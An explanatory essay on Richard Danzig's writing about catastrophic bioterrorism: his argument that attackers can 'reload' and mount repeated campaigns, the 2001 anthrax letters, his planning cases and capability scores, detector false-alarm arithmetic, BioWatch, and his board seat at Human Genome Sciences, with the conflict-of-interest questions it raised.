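# Richard Danzig on catastrophic bioterrorism and biodefense

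## Danzig's biodefense work and the events behind it

Richard Danzig (born 1944) is an American lawyer and former Secretary of the Navy who has written about biological attack, and advised the US government on it, since the 1990s. He made his name in the field by arguing that a country has to prepare for a campaign of repeated attacks by the same attacker, not only for a single disaster. He reasons that someone who has produced a biological weapon can probably produce more and strike again, an ability he calls "reload".

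Danzig came to biodefense (a country's measures to prevent, detect, withstand and recover from biological attack) as a defense manager, not a biologist. He has a law degree from Yale and a doctorate in history from Oxford. He worked on manpower and logistics at the Pentagon under President Carter, then was a partner in the law firm Latham & Watkins from 1981 to 1993. President Clinton appointed him Under Secretary of the Navy (November 1993 to May 1997) and later Secretary (November 1998 to January 2001). After leaving office, he became a consultant on bioterrorism to the Defense Department and later to the Department of Homeland Security. He also chaired the board of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that published some of his later work.

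### Biological weapons and contagion

A biological weapon is a living organism, usually microscopic, or a product of one, used to do harm. In practice this means bacteria, viruses and toxins, which are poisons made by living things. Danzig acknowledged in *Catastrophic Bioterrorism* (2003) that the category is not clear-cut, since ricin, a poison from castor seeds, falls under both the chemical and biological weapons treaties.

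Defense planning depends heavily on whether a disease spreads from person to person. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, divide the terrorist threat into contagious and noncontagious diseases. Smallpox and Ebola are contagious, so an outbreak can spread far beyond the people an attacker first infects. Anthrax, the standard example of a noncontagious threat, generally affects only people who were directly exposed.

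Anthrax is no less serious a problem than smallpox. Danzig (2009), in *A Policymaker’s Guide to Bioterrorism and What to Do About It*, estimated that either disease could kill tens of thousands of people. For anthrax, he was considering an aerosol attack, in which the attacker releases the agent into the air for people to inhale. Anthrax spores also persist, and he thought leftover contamination might keep causing deaths in Manhattan for decades. Smallpox would leave much less contamination, but it could kill more people and frighten many more.

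The two diseases also require different government responses. After an anthrax release, officials must find the people who breathed it in and treat them, preferably before they feel ill. After a smallpox release, they must also keep those people from infecting others. Both responses depend on medical countermeasures, the official term for the drugs, vaccines and antitoxins that prevent or treat the disease an attack causes.

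### From the 1996 paper to the anthrax letters

In January 1996, while still Under Secretary, Danzig argued to the military in *Biological Warfare* (Danzig 1996) that the national security establishment was neglecting a serious weakness it could reduce at fairly small cost. He complained that colleagues tended to regard defense against biological weapons as either unnecessary or "too hard". Recent events supported his argument. Iraq was found to have had a substantial biological program, which it continued to conceal from United Nations inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had also been pursuing biological weapons, and no Western intelligence agency had noticed.

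The paper's seven recommendations covered masks, detectors, specially trained units, intelligence, coordination between agencies and closer work with the pharmaceutical industry on antibiotics. Danzig's first recommendation, which cost nothing, was that the Pentagon stop thinking in terms of "weapons of mass destruction", because the phrase lumps biological weapons together with nuclear and chemical ones that call for quite different defenses. For example, counting enemy warheads makes sense for nuclear arms control but doesn't help against a weapon that a small laboratory can produce.

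The 1996 paper is mostly about soldiers and hostile states. It also mentions terrorists and civil defense, but neither is central. It does not include the idea of repeated attack, which Danzig began writing about after the autumn of 2001.

About a week after the September 11 hijackings, someone began mailing anthrax spores to journalists and politicians in roughly half a dozen letters. Investigators recovered four, all postmarked Trenton, New Jersey. The National Security Council's *National Strategy for Countering Biological Threats* (2009) puts the toll at 22 people infected and 5 dead. Eleven of the 22 had inhalational anthrax, which comes from breathing in spores, and all five who died were in this group. More than 30,000 other people needed antibiotics as a precaution.

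The strain on public services was out of proportion to those numbers. By Danzig's account, the letters stretched the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention close to its limit, while fire crews, laboratories and police struggled with calls from people who had found white powder. Cleaning up was worse, and when he finished his paper in June 2003, decontaminating one Washington mail facility was still taking up so much of the country's capacity that nobody had started on a second contaminated facility in New Jersey.

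The FBI took about seven years to establish who had carried out the attack, a task specialists call attribution, and concluded that a lone American was responsible. Danzig has stressed how lucky the FBI was, since the culprit himself had handed over matching samples in response to a subpoena.

Danzig nicknamed the episode "5/11", for five deaths among eleven inhalational cases, and argued that it had exposed a greater national vulnerability than 9/11 had. He reasoned that if a handful of letters could swamp the responsible agencies, several large attacks in a row might overwhelm them. That extrapolation needs further support, because five deaths from a few letters are weak evidence of what an aerosol attack on a city would do. But it explains why he spent the following decade writing about cities and civilians, when he had earlier written about troops.

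### The later papers

The National Defense University published *Catastrophic Bioterrorism* in August 2003, with Pentagon funding. Danzig had found microbiologists, police officers, detector engineers and hospital administrators each working on the piece they knew best, with no common picture of what they were defending against. The paper was meant to give federal agencies a shared way of thinking about the problem, based on four specified attack scenarios called planning cases. Every agency would derive its requirements from these scenarios and measure its progress against them.

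Danzig's next paper, *After an Attack* (Danzig, Kleinfeld and Bleek 2007), aimed to show that the United States had invested in preparing professionals but had offered ordinary citizens little beyond rhetoric. According to the summary CNAS published with it, the paper assessed whether existing preparations would meet six basic expectations citizens would have of their government after an anthrax or smallpox attack. The paper concluded that the preparations would probably fail. The University of Pittsburgh's Center for Biosecurity named it among ten notable biosecurity publications of the year.

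In *Preparing for Catastrophic Bioterrorism*, Danzig (2008) tried to supply the long-term strategy he thought the country lacked. The text had circulated inside government since early 2006, and by the time he published it he had grown impatient. He pointed out that more than six years had passed since the letters, longer than the Second World War, and that homeland security officials were still struggling to define a strategy. He described what they had as "an agglomeration of tactics presented as a strategy".

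The *Policymaker's Guide* of December 2009 brings these years of work together for non-specialist officials and ends with ten recommendations. It also distinguishes between a threat and a risk, which the earlier papers had not done clearly. Danzig wrote that al Qaeda was a threat, a particular enemy that the United States could probably destroy. He called the availability of weapons capable of mass killing a risk, which would outlast al Qaeda and which any other group, state or individual might exploit. He thought the phrase "war on terror" had conflated the two, and that agencies trained to fight the current enemy would keep putting off preparation for the longer-term problem.

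In 2011 Danzig and several co-authors published a study of Aum Shinrikyo through CNAS. They wanted to learn from an actual case how a terrorist group develops biological and chemical weapons and what difficulties it faces.

### His influence in Washington

It is hard to determine how much of this the government adopted. In an endnote to the 2003 paper, Danzig reported that a task force of the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, had "embraced" his planning cases in November 2002. He gave page numbers, but "embraced" is his own description, and an advisory panel's endorsement does not bind the government.

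In December 2009, Danzig cited the White House strategy of November 2009 as acknowledging the danger of repeated attack, and the text supports his reading. The National Security Council wrote that biological threats "lend themselves to permitting an aggressor to conduct multiple attacks in different areas", whether at the same time or one after another. The United States (2009) included the same passage in the paper it submitted to that year's meeting of the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons.

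The idea had therefore reached official policy, but it is unclear whether it came from Danzig, because the passage mentions neither him nor "reload". Its drafters also drew a narrower lesson than he did, concluding that investigators must identify and catch the perpetrator quickly, before the next attack. Danzig wanted that too, but his first recommendation in 2003 was that the government should set its resource requirements assuming that several cities would be hit in quick succession, which is far more expensive.

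In 2008 Danzig wrote that the government had recently acted on several of his recommendations. He said his work had encouraged some of those steps, while others had resulted from independent efforts.

The best evidence of Danzig's standing comes from officials who dealt with him, many of whom spoke to the Los Angeles Times reporter David Willman. *Anthrax drug brings $334 million to Pentagon advisor's biotech firm* (Willman, 2013) is also the main source on Danzig's business interests. From early 2002, Danzig ran invitation-only seminars on anthrax and other biological threats, with Pentagon money and the support of Paul Wolfowitz, then Deputy Secretary of Defense. Stephen Reeves, a retired general who led the Defense Department's preparations for chemical and biological warfare, recalled that Danzig would describe one anthrax attack following another, then go around the room asking each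 responsible official what he was going to do now.

Philip Russell, a biodefense official in the George W. Bush administration, told Willman that the seminars created a consensus about the threat and rallied support for stockpiling drugs. John Vitko, a senior official at Homeland Security under Bush and Obama, said he often asked for Danzig's advice. He thought the advice had informed decisions about what kinds of countermeasures the country needed and how many.

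From 2006, Danzig served with Vitko on a panel that gave senior officials confidential assessments of gaps in the nation's biological defenses. After advising Barack Obama's 2008 campaign, he joined the Defense Policy Board and the President's Intelligence Advisory Board.

These are recollections, mostly from people who admired him. They are good evidence that officials listened to him, but they are not enough to separate his influence from that of the letters, which had already convinced most of Washington that anthrax was worth worrying about.

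### Human Genome Sciences

In May 2001, four months before the September 11 attacks, Danzig joined the board of Human Genome Sciences, a biotechnology company in Rockville, Maryland. After the anthrax letters, the company began work on an antitoxin called raxibacumab. It neutralizes the poison that the anthrax bacterium releases in the body, rather than killing the bacterium as antibiotics do, so it might still help a patient whose infection antibiotics could not treat. Danzig told Willman that he had encouraged the project as a board member because he thought it would be good for both the public and the company.

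The company announced the drug in March 2003. In May its chief executive told a House committee that the company needed a federal commitment to buy the drug. In August Danzig published *Catastrophic Bioterrorism*, in which he warned of antibiotic-resistant anthrax and urged the government to give great priority to a third kind of treatment besides vaccines and antibiotics. He listed antitoxins as one of several candidates and recommended starting production of a chosen drug as soon as possible.

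The government first ordered 20,000 doses in 2006 for $174 million, then another 45,000 from 2009 onward for $160 million. By 2013 it was still the only customer. Danzig served on the board for eleven years, until August 2012, and received at least $1,054,255 in fees and from company stock and options.

Federal law bars government consultants from advising on matters in which a company they help direct has a financial interest. Danzig denied having a conflict. He said he had never lobbied for the purchase of raxibacumab and had advised only on general policy, staying out of particular procurements. He also said he had listed the directorship on the confidential forms that advisers file each year, and would have told officials about it if he had thought it might lead them to discount his views. "I feel that I've acted very properly with regard to this," he told Willman. Willman reported no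 finding by any authority that Danzig had broken the law.

Several of the officials saw it differently once they knew. Russell called it "a horrible conflict of interest". Vitko and five other current or former officials who had conferred with Danzig had been unaware of the directorship, though one former Bush official remembered Danzig telling him about it at their first meeting.

Of the seven papers on bioterrorism that Willman found, only *Catastrophic Bioterrorism* disclosed the tie. In an endnote, Danzig told readers that he was a director, that he had encouraged the antitoxin work, and that they should judge whether this had colored his views. His biography on the last page also lists the directorship. Vitko had read the paper, and both he and Russell appear in its list of experts consulted. Danzig did disclose the tie in print, but he can hardly claim that the people advising on drug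 purchases had noticed it.

Danzig's distinction between general policy and particular procurement is also less clear than it sounds, because when very few companies have a product in a category, arguing for the category comes close to arguing for the product. William Haseltine, who ran Human Genome Sciences at the time, described the government as having "an empty box" for antibiotic-resistant anthrax, which his company was able to fill. Danzig had written that other suppliers could provide an antitoxin, and the government did stockpile a similar drug from a Canadian firm.

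The conflict of interest matters most for Danzig's claim that a resistant strain of anthrax would be "quite easy" to develop. Paul Keim, a geneticist and anthrax expert at Northern Arizona University, told Willman that the task was beyond even someone with graduate training, and that the resulting strain would typically no longer be lethal. Danzig acknowledged in an endnote that resistance might reduce virulence, but the main text gives little sense of this. This was his boldest technical claim and it favored his financial interest, so a reader has good reason to want a second opinion. The conflict casts less doubt on his wider concern with biological attack, which he had been pressing inside the Pentagon five years before he joined the board.

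## Why biological attacks can be repeated

Danzig introduced the ideas of reload and a campaign together in 2003. Reload is an attacker's ability to replenish his supplies and strike again, and a campaign is the series of attacks he might carry out with that ability. Most of Danzig's evidence concerns reload.

Danzig credited the term "campaign" to Larry Gershwin of the Central Intelligence Agency. To explain why it mattered, he pointed out that military commanders are trained to ask, when under fire, whether an attack is the first in a series, because the answer affects their tactics and where they commit their resources. He thought the people planning defenses against bioterrorism had neglected that question.

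### From one attack to several

Danzig's argument starts from the premise that a group that had made a small amount of a usable agent could make much more with far less effort. He accepted that making the first small amount is a real technical challenge. The premise therefore applies only to groups that already have a working weapon, and such groups may be rare. Danzig also wrote in an endnote that larger volumes may force a group to change its methods and make it more likely that someone will notice.

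His next premise is that stocks are easy to hide, because enough material for a catastrophe takes up little space and, unlike nuclear material, gives off no detectable radiation. In 2009 Danzig called the American record of detecting biological programs "miserable". The Soviet Union ran one with thousands of employees for almost two decades before a defector revealed it. When the Rajneeshi cult sickened about 600 people in Oregon with salmonella in the 1980s, officials blamed natural causes for more than a year, until a defector told them the truth. These cases are good evidence that outsiders miss secret programs, but weaker evidence that they would miss a group in the middle of a campaign, when every police force in the country would be looking for it.

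The attack is also nearly invisible. Danzig expected an aerosol attack to go unnoticed for hours even where detectors were operating. Elsewhere it might go unnoticed for more than a day, until patients began arriving at emergency rooms in large numbers. A detector shows only that the wind has carried the agent to that spot, so officials would not know where the attacker had been. By then he could have reached another city with the rest of his supply.

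Danzig concluded that planners must expect a campaign of repeated attacks. In his 2009 example, an attack infects tens of thousands of people in New York, and others follow in Washington, San Francisco, St. Louis and then New York again. He thought this would raise "existential problems" for the United States. His premises show only that an attacker could carry out such a campaign, so he needs a further argument to show that one would want to.

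### Hijackings and nuclear weapons

Danzig developed the idea by contrasting biological attacks with September 11. Al Qaeda could not quickly repeat that attack, because it had used up trained pilots who were willing to die, and because the method depended partly on surprise. Passengers on the fourth plane fought back once they understood what was happening. The authorities grounded airliners and later sent fighter aircraft to patrol over cities. Months afterward, passengers and crew overpowered a man trying to set off a bomb in his shoe.

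The government could defend against mailed attacks by closing the postal system, though at great economic cost. Danzig saw no equivalent defense against an aerosol attack, because "we cannot shut down the atmosphere".

Danzig put biological and nuclear weapons on the same level of destructiveness, but he expected a terrorist nuclear explosion to be a single devastating incident, after which the government could turn to recovery and retaliation. He thought terrorists who stole or bought nuclear material would probably have enough for only one weapon or a few. But a group that learns to make a biological weapon keeps that skill after the first attack and can teach it to others.

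The comparison with nuclear terrorism is stronger than the one with the September 11 hijackings. A shortage of material limits a nuclear terrorist whatever the defenders do. The hijackers' method failed afterward largely because defenders had learned from it, and defenders would also learn something from a first biological attack.

### How a campaign could wear down a government

Danzig's argument about motive goes back to a May 1999 talk, which Alexander, Danzig and colleagues (2017) reprinted in *Biological Terrorism*. He described modern conflict as a battle of wills, in which an enemy hurts civilians to weaken their confidence in their government and their willingness to keep fighting. He imagined a terrorist group that proves it has anthrax and then names Denver as its target. He thought the disruption would be enormous even if the group released nothing.

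By 2003 Danzig had added "reload", the ability to attack repeatedly, to his account of the threat. He worried less about terrorists who treat violence as an end in itself, such as people who believe they are starting the apocalypse, than about groups that use terror for a political purpose. He saw these groups as competing with the government over whether it could keep the population safe and maintain its morale. Conventional terrorist attacks reach a climax and end. Repeated biological attacks would keep showing people that their government could not protect them, and would force it to spend more and more for a modest amount of protection. In the extreme case, the country would exhaust its ability to respond while the attacker could still reload.

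Officials would also tire. When foot and mouth disease spread among British livestock from February to August 2001, a small number of people tried to manage a long emergency as if it were a short one. British studies later emphasized the harm caused by their fatigue. Danzig therefore had some evidence that a long crisis could exhaust staff and supplies, but he offered much less for his claim that repeated attacks would break public morale.

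Danzig's 2008 distinction between contained and comprehensive catastrophes explains how a campaign could do more damage than the same number of separate disasters. In a contained catastrophe, such as Hurricane Katrina, the stricken area gets help from outside, but in a comprehensive one it does not. Too many places may need help at once, or cities not yet hit may keep their supplies because they fear being next. Help may also fail to arrive because transport and communications have broken down or officials have restricted movement.

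Outside help would matter a great deal after a large attack. In 2009 Danzig compared the million or so people who might seek care with the roughly 3,250 patients a day that Washington-area emergency rooms could see. He admitted that the figure of a million had no strong basis in data, but even a tenth of it would equal about a month of normal emergency-room traffic.

Danzig thought that a significant anthrax attack on more than one American city would cause a comprehensive catastrophe, and that an attack on a single city might be enough. The second possibility follows from his point about hoarding. If mayors believe that another attack is coming, they will hold on to their drugs and staff, so a single attack could cause some of the damage of a campaign even if the attacker has nothing left.

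### Why retaliation is a weak deterrent

A government that threatens to retaliate has to know whom to punish. In 2003 Danzig pointed out that the United States usually demands strong evidence before it strikes back, and that attributing the bombing of a Pan Am airliner over Lockerbie to Libya had taken years. He thought terrorists who used biological weapons covertly would be even harder to identify. Some might welcome retaliation if they expected it to turn opinion against the United States.

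Where a disease occurs naturally, investigators may first have to establish that there has been an attack. Then they have to collect and analyze the agent, and even a good analysis may not lead them to a person. The FBI's investigation of the anthrax letters took seven years, despite advantages that Danzig did not expect future investigators to have. The envelopes had preserved clean samples, whereas an aerosol attack would leave contaminated traces on surfaces and altered traces in victims' bodies. The FBI could also compare the spores with stocks held in American laboratories, which would be impossible if the attacker had a hidden source. And the attacks had stopped, so the investigators had time. Danzig acknowledged in 2009 that some people still disputed the outcome.

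The Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard, has gone further, saying this uncertainty makes retaliation "practically impossible". That claim is too strong when the attacker is a government. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, argued in a 1999 talk that the long-standing norm against biological weapons makes deterrence more effective. He said that if Iraq had used such weapons in the 1991 Gulf War, many people would have thought a drastic reprisal justified.

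Danzig in effect replied that a hostile leader could attribute an attack to someone else. In his 1999 talk, he imagined a leader who tells Washington that a sympathetic terrorist group will attack unless the United States stops bombing his country, and who claims to disapprove of the group's plans. A nuclear response would be hard to justify. The threat of retaliation is even weaker against individuals and small groups, who may have no territory to bomb.

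Danzig still saw some role for deterrence. In 2009 he argued that terrorists might avoid biological weapons if they came to believe the weapons would cost too much or achieve too little.

### Three difficult cases

Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, was a former mathematics professor who attacked 16 times over 18 years before his capture, improving his pipe bombs as he went. Danzig has often asked what would have happened if Kaczynski had been a biologist. The example supports Danzig's view that a careful individual can evade the police for a long time. But Kaczynski used explosives, so the ability to attack repeatedly is not unique to biology.

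Danzig's claim must therefore depend on scale. A pipe bomber can strike many times but hurts only a few people each time, and a terrorist with a nuclear weapon could kill many people but probably only once. A biological attacker would differ from both by being able to cause mass casualties more than once. If most real biological attacks were small, reload would make them a serious police problem, but they would not threaten the country's ability to function.

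The anthrax letters also complicate Danzig's argument. He called them a small but vivid example of repeated attack, and thought that more letters would probably have closed the postal system, after which the sender could have switched to another method. Yet the letters stopped while the sender was still free. The sender may have run out of material, which would count against the premise that supplies are easy to replenish, or may have chosen to stop, which would mean that an attacker who can reload may still decide against a campaign. One case can't establish how often either would happen, but it shows that a government should not treat a first attack as proof that more will follow.

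A single release of a contagious disease such as smallpox could keep causing new cases without further effort by the attacker. The ability to attack again, which Danzig called "reload," therefore adds less to the danger than it does with noncontagious diseases, but he argued that it would still shape the response. People in unaffected cities would realize that the attacker could strike there next, and ordinary cases of measles or chickenpox would add to the alarm. So he expected the government to need a national vaccination campaign even if local vaccination could have controlled the known cases.

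A contagious weapon also suits the calculating political terrorist in Danzig's argument poorly, because he could not pause an epidemic in return for concessions or keep it away from his own supporters. In *Countering Bioterrorism* (2007), the Washington defense think tank CSBA judged that a contagious and highly virulent engineered agent would be the most dangerous biological weapon, but probably the least likely in the near term. Reload matters most for noncontagious agents such as anthrax, because an attacker who wants many more victims has to release the agent again.

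### What would change after a first attack

The country would be on alert for a second attack. The National Academies describe such an alert in the autumn of 2001, when the Centers for Disease Control told doctors and laboratories nationwide to watch for unusual symptoms, and the health department authorized shipments totaling 50 tons from the national drug stockpile. When inhalational anthrax killed a man in Florida, 15 investigators flew there on a chartered jet. With preparations like these, doctors should recognize a second attack sooner and treat more people before they fall ill.

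Danzig accepted that alertness would help. After a first attack, he expected officials to test the air more often, tolerate more false alarms, and use the results to reassure cities that had not been attacked. But these measures would mostly reduce the harm from each attack, leaving the attacker free to carry out the next. Some measures would also work too slowly. In 2003 experts generally believed the anthrax vaccine took 35 days to confer immunity, so vaccinating people after one attack would not protect them against another a week later.

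For this reason, Danzig considered stopping repeat attacks more important than preventing the first one or dealing with its effects. He wanted the government to be able to catch the attacker between attacks, or at least block his method, and he complained that it was making almost no effort to develop this ability. In 2003 he scored American defenses against anthrax and smallpox from zero to ten and gave interdiction, his term for this task, a zero for both, though he told readers not to take the numbers too seriously.

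Danzig did not estimate the chance of catching an attacker between attacks, but invented odds can show how much interdiction could matter. If the police had a one-in-five chance of catching the attacker after each attack, before he struck again, he would have about a 41 percent chance of reaching the fifth attack in Danzig's example. If they had a one-in-twenty chance each time, his chance would rise to about 81 percent. These figures suggest that even a modest ability to catch attackers would make long campaigns much less likely, which gives less reason to expect one and more reason to invest in interdiction.

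In the 1999 talk he also argued that if the government coped well with a first incident, fewer people would want to imitate it.

Responding to repeated attacks depends on work done beforehand. After Pearl Harbor, the United States had time to organize and train for war. Danzig warned that a biological attacker might not allow such a pause. He compared the situation to soccer, which lacks the regular breaks that let American football teams huddle and plan.

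## How to plan and build defenses

The four planning cases that Danzig proposed in 2003 for the whole federal government were:

- an aerosol anthrax attack on a large city
- an aerosol smallpox attack on a large city
- botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison, in cold drinks
- foot-and-mouth disease among cattle, sheep and pigs

Danzig used the Navy as one model for planning around shared attack scenarios. Ship commanders and designers have a common picture of how an enemy might attack a ship, so they can argue usefully about armor or missiles. With a shared bioterrorism scenario, a hospital administrator and a detector engineer would likewise plan for the same number of infected people, which Danzig assumed to be 200,000 in both his anthrax and smallpox scenarios.

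Danzig didn't expect a real attack to match any of the four cases. He called them "an anvil against which to hammer out capabilities", and he thought those capabilities would help against other diseases. Plague, for instance, is contagious like smallpox and bacterial like anthrax, so a country prepared for those two diseases would have most of what it needed, though it would still lack a vaccine and tests specific to plague.

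*Possible Is Not Plausible* (Arnold and Mauroni, 2026) argues that nightmare scenarios wrongly dominate policy on unconventional weapons. Danzig had addressed this concern in 2003, arguing that most near-term attacks would be smaller versions of his cases, so preparing for the large ones would cover the rest. That reasoning works for hospital beds and drug supplies, but less well for detectors, since outdoor air samplers would probably have missed the anthrax letters.

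He also saw that fixed cases could make planners rigid, so he proposed a "Case 5 Committee" of scientists and intelligence officers. It would meet at least twice a year to look for new dangers, suggest what intelligence agencies should watch for, and change the cases when necessary.

### Scoring the defenses

Danzig scored ten capabilities on a scale of zero to ten, first as they stood at the time and then as they would stand if the trends of 2003 continued. The scores are rough, but their pattern is informative.

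| Capability | Anthrax, 2003 | Anthrax, 6–10 years later | Smallpox, 2003 | Smallpox, 6–10 years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 2 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Drugs and vaccines | 5 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Decontamination | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Interdiction (stopping the attacker) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Intelligence | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Disease surveillance and diagnosis | 7 | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| Simulation and exercises | 2 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
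| Counterproliferation (limiting access to agents and expertise) | 1 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Civilian preparation | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Consequence management (coping with the aftermath) | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Smallpox and anthrax differ most in counterproliferation. Controls on access do much to protect against smallpox, because it no longer occurs in nature and very few people could get hold of it, but they achieve little against anthrax, which does occur in nature. A single policy for "biological weapons" would miss that difference. Both diseases have a zero for interdiction, which is a gap they share.

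The score for anthrax drugs and vaccines rises to 7 in the medium term, then falls to 4 because Danzig expected attackers to find ways around existing treatments. He already acknowledged that a stockpile could become less useful over time.

The method has two weaknesses. Danzig meant to list each score beside the money spent on that capability, but he put a question mark in place of every dollar figure, so the tables can't show where more spending would help most. The scores also don't show how much the capabilities depend on each other. Danzig pointed out in 2009 that an alarm is of little use without drugs, and that drugs are of little use unless a city can hand them out in time, typically within 48 hours of an attack. A score of 5 for drugs may therefore add little protection if consequence management scores only 1.

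### Why most alarms would be false

The value of a detector depends heavily on the response to its alarms, because even an accurate detector can produce mostly false ones. Danzig imagined a detector that samples the air once an hour and gives the wrong answer 1 percent of the time. If an attacker releases an agent over a city for five hours in a year, the detector has only a 1 in 100 chance of missing the attack in the first hour, and it will sound about five times during the attack. But it will also sound in 1 percent of the year's other 8,755 hours, or about 88 times. When the alarm sounds, the chance that an attack is under way is therefore about 5 in 93, or a little over 5 percent.

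If ten cities had detectors and one of them was attacked, there would be about 876 false alarms in the year. Danzig wrote in his main text that such a system would produce 175 false alarms while alerting officials to one real attack. But the attack would set off five correct hourly alarms, and 175 is the number of false alarms for each of those. His endnotes give the right number per attack, more than 870. The error makes the problem look a fifth as large as it is, but it doesn't affect his conclusion. For five in six alarms to be true across the ten cities, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000.

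One remedy he mentioned is to wait for two positive samples in a row. If the errors were independent, this would cut the false alarms in one city from 88 a year to about one, but delay each alarm by an hour. The errors may well not be independent, because pollen or construction dust that causes a false positive at noon could still be there at one o'clock. In practice, operators weeded out false alarms by sending suspicious samples to a laboratory for a genetic test, which took about six hours, and then trying to grow the organism, which took another day or more.

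The number of false alarms officials should accept depends on what an alarm sets off. Danzig thought a false alarm might be tolerable if it only put the police on alert, but not if it started a mass panic. The number also depends on how likely an attack is, so he wanted separate detector standards for ordinary times and for the period after a first attack. Suppose that after a first attack, officials had reason to expect five hours of attack on their city within a month, instead of within a year. The same detector would give about seven false alarms and five true ones, so each alarm would have roughly a 40 percent chance of being real. Waiting for confirmation could be reasonable when the attack was expected within a year, but would be a terrible risk when it was expected within a month.

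Danzig expected each false alarm to do more harm after an attack, because people would react to it faster, but he thought the country would accept that harm.

### When a warning is still useful

Engineers building a faster detector need to know how fast it must be. Danzig argued that the value of speed increases in steps, and he called the periods in which a warning can still change the outcome "windows of reward".

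For anthrax, he set the detection window at 8 to 10 hours. His scenario assumes an evening attack, so with a system that fast, officials could tell people by morning to stay home, as they do on snow days, and keep commuters and schoolchildren out of the contaminated area. The detection systems of 2003 needed one to two days. By then, on his assumptions, some 10,000 people would be ill. If a quarter of them went to Washington's five major emergency rooms, the number of patients there would more than triple, and doctors would learn of the attack almost as soon as the detector operators did.

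He may have underestimated the value of the later warning. In his own scenario, 95 percent of the infected would still have no symptoms after two days, and learning of the attack even a few hours before emergency rooms detected it would help officials start treating them. But a warning that late would not help the morning commuters.

The detection window for smallpox is 24 to 48 hours. Vaccination within about four days of exposure probably protects a person, though Danzig acknowledged that the evidence was limited. The first patients would not fall ill for about a week, so a detector that took a day or more would still give warning days before hospitals could. The bottleneck for smallpox was vaccination. The Centers for Disease Control had asked each big city to plan for 118,000 vaccinations a day. At that rate, a city warned 24 hours after exposure could vaccinate about 350,000 people in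 time, a tenth of the population of greater Washington.

The comparison between anthrax and smallpox is the best argument for Danzig's method. A detector too slow to give overnight warning of anthrax would be fast enough for smallpox, but its speed would help only if someone also built a much faster vaccination system. Danzig thought that if the government didn't build one, the case for offering people smallpox vaccine before an attack became much stronger.

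### The record of BioWatch

As Danzig finished the 2003 paper, the government was setting up BioWatch, a network of air samplers in American cities. Staff collected the samples every 24 hours, and that interval alone made a reliable overnight warning impossible.

In 2009 Danzig thought the investment had been justified, but there were too few detectors, spread too widely, and analysis was slow. Reaching a firm judgment could take 24 of the 48 hours available for distributing drugs. The system also relied on mayors or the president being willing to shut down a city because one laboratory official had confirmed one positive result. He wanted detectors to cost about a tenth as much, so that cities could install many more and wait for positive results from several before taking drastic action. That would have eased the false-alarm problem he had calculated, at least for a release large enough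 to reach several detectors.

Danzig expected automated detectors to eliminate much of the delay. Homeland Security canceled its planned automated version of BioWatch in 2014, and congressional auditors concluded the following year that the department lacked reliable information about how well the existing system could detect an attack. No aerosol attack has tested it. By the standard Danzig set in 2003, it partially succeeded for smallpox and failed for anthrax.

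### From a list of agents to the unpredictable

By 2009 Danzig had lost confidence in planning defenses around a list of specific agents. The government was planning to make and store about half a billion doses of drugs and vaccines against the agents on its list. He compared this to strengthening the forts of the Maginot Line, the French border defenses that the German army went around in 1940. Attackers could see what a country had stockpiled and choose a different agent, and a new drug typically took about ten years to develop.

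Danzig had earlier compared biodefense to Britain's position in the 1930s, when bombers seemed unstoppable and a research program produced a working air defense within five years. In the same passage, he wrote that he now thought the comparison misleading, because the British knew what a bomber was and could design defenses against it.

Danzig considered three ways of preparing for an unknown agent. Researchers could look for drugs that work against many diseases, or for ways to strengthen people's immune systems temporarily. He supported both but noted that if either were easy, researchers would have done it long ago for natural diseases. The third way, which he thought might be more fruitful, was to build the capacity to design, test and manufacture a specific countermeasure quickly once the agent was known. But he cautioned that even if development took only weeks, an attacker could strike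 repeatedly in the meantime and alter the agent once a treatment appeared.

This only partly contradicts the four cases. In 2003 Danzig had already recommended defenses that work against more than one agent, and the falling score for anthrax drugs anticipated the Maginot argument. But the Case 5 Committee was supposed to keep the list current, and in 2009 he wrote that the question was no longer whether to amend the list, but how to proceed without an adequate one. He had given up on the cases as a guide to which drugs to buy, but he still used scenarios to rehearse decisions, and his first recommendation in 2009 depended on them.

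Danzig recommended a detailed plan for one city, preferably New York, built around one or two specified attacks. National plans assigned responsibilities to agencies but didn't cover whether people should leave or stay indoors after a positive anthrax sample, or whether the trains should run. Officials objected that the answers would depend on the details of the attack. Danzig replied that they would have almost no details when they had to decide, so they might as well think it through while they had time. He described how San Francisco might order an evacuation while Oakland, across the bay, tried to keep people out.

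The other nine recommendations were:

- clearer federal and local roles
- better assessment of aerosol attacks
- interdiction
- decontamination
- citizen self-care
- private partners
- international cooperation
- influencing potential attackers
- preparing for the unpredictable

Danzig pointed out that decontaminating two postal facilities after the anthrax letters had taken two years and cost about $200 million. He wrote that the government was overfunding drug development compared with decontamination, although he was then a director of a drug company.

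Danzig argued that a stricken city would have too few doctors and hospital beds, so most people would have to look after themselves and their families. He wanted the government to find out what ordinary people can usefully do. He proposed spending about $20 million a year on self-care research, which would answer questions such as whether to vacuum a home after an anthrax attack. Officials would write the advice in advance and deliver it by phone and through people the public trusts, such as family doctors and clergy.

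### Persuading attackers not to try

To discourage terrorists from using biological weapons, Danzig favored quietly encouraging religious and ethical condemnation of these weapons, because terrorists with political aims depend on supporters. He also suggested spreading stories of failure and false information about how to make them. Imprisoned members of Aum Shinrikyo told him in interviews in Tokyo that when the group gave up on biological weapons, its members concluded that the US government had planted the idea to mislead them.

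Visible defenses could also discourage attacks. Danzig thought the large American stockpile of smallpox vaccine might put off a terrorist who wanted to weaken the United States, because an epidemic would do more harm to countries without one. So a stockpile can be useful even if it removes only one of an attacker's options. However, his own papers worked against the broader effort to discourage attacks, because anyone could read in them that the obstacles to making a biological weapon were modest.

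The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* (August 2026), led by Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, bases a national strategy on this idea. The strategy aims to make adversaries less confident that an attack will succeed, spread or bring any advantage. That suits Danzig's calculating political terrorist, but it offers little against someone who wants only to kill.

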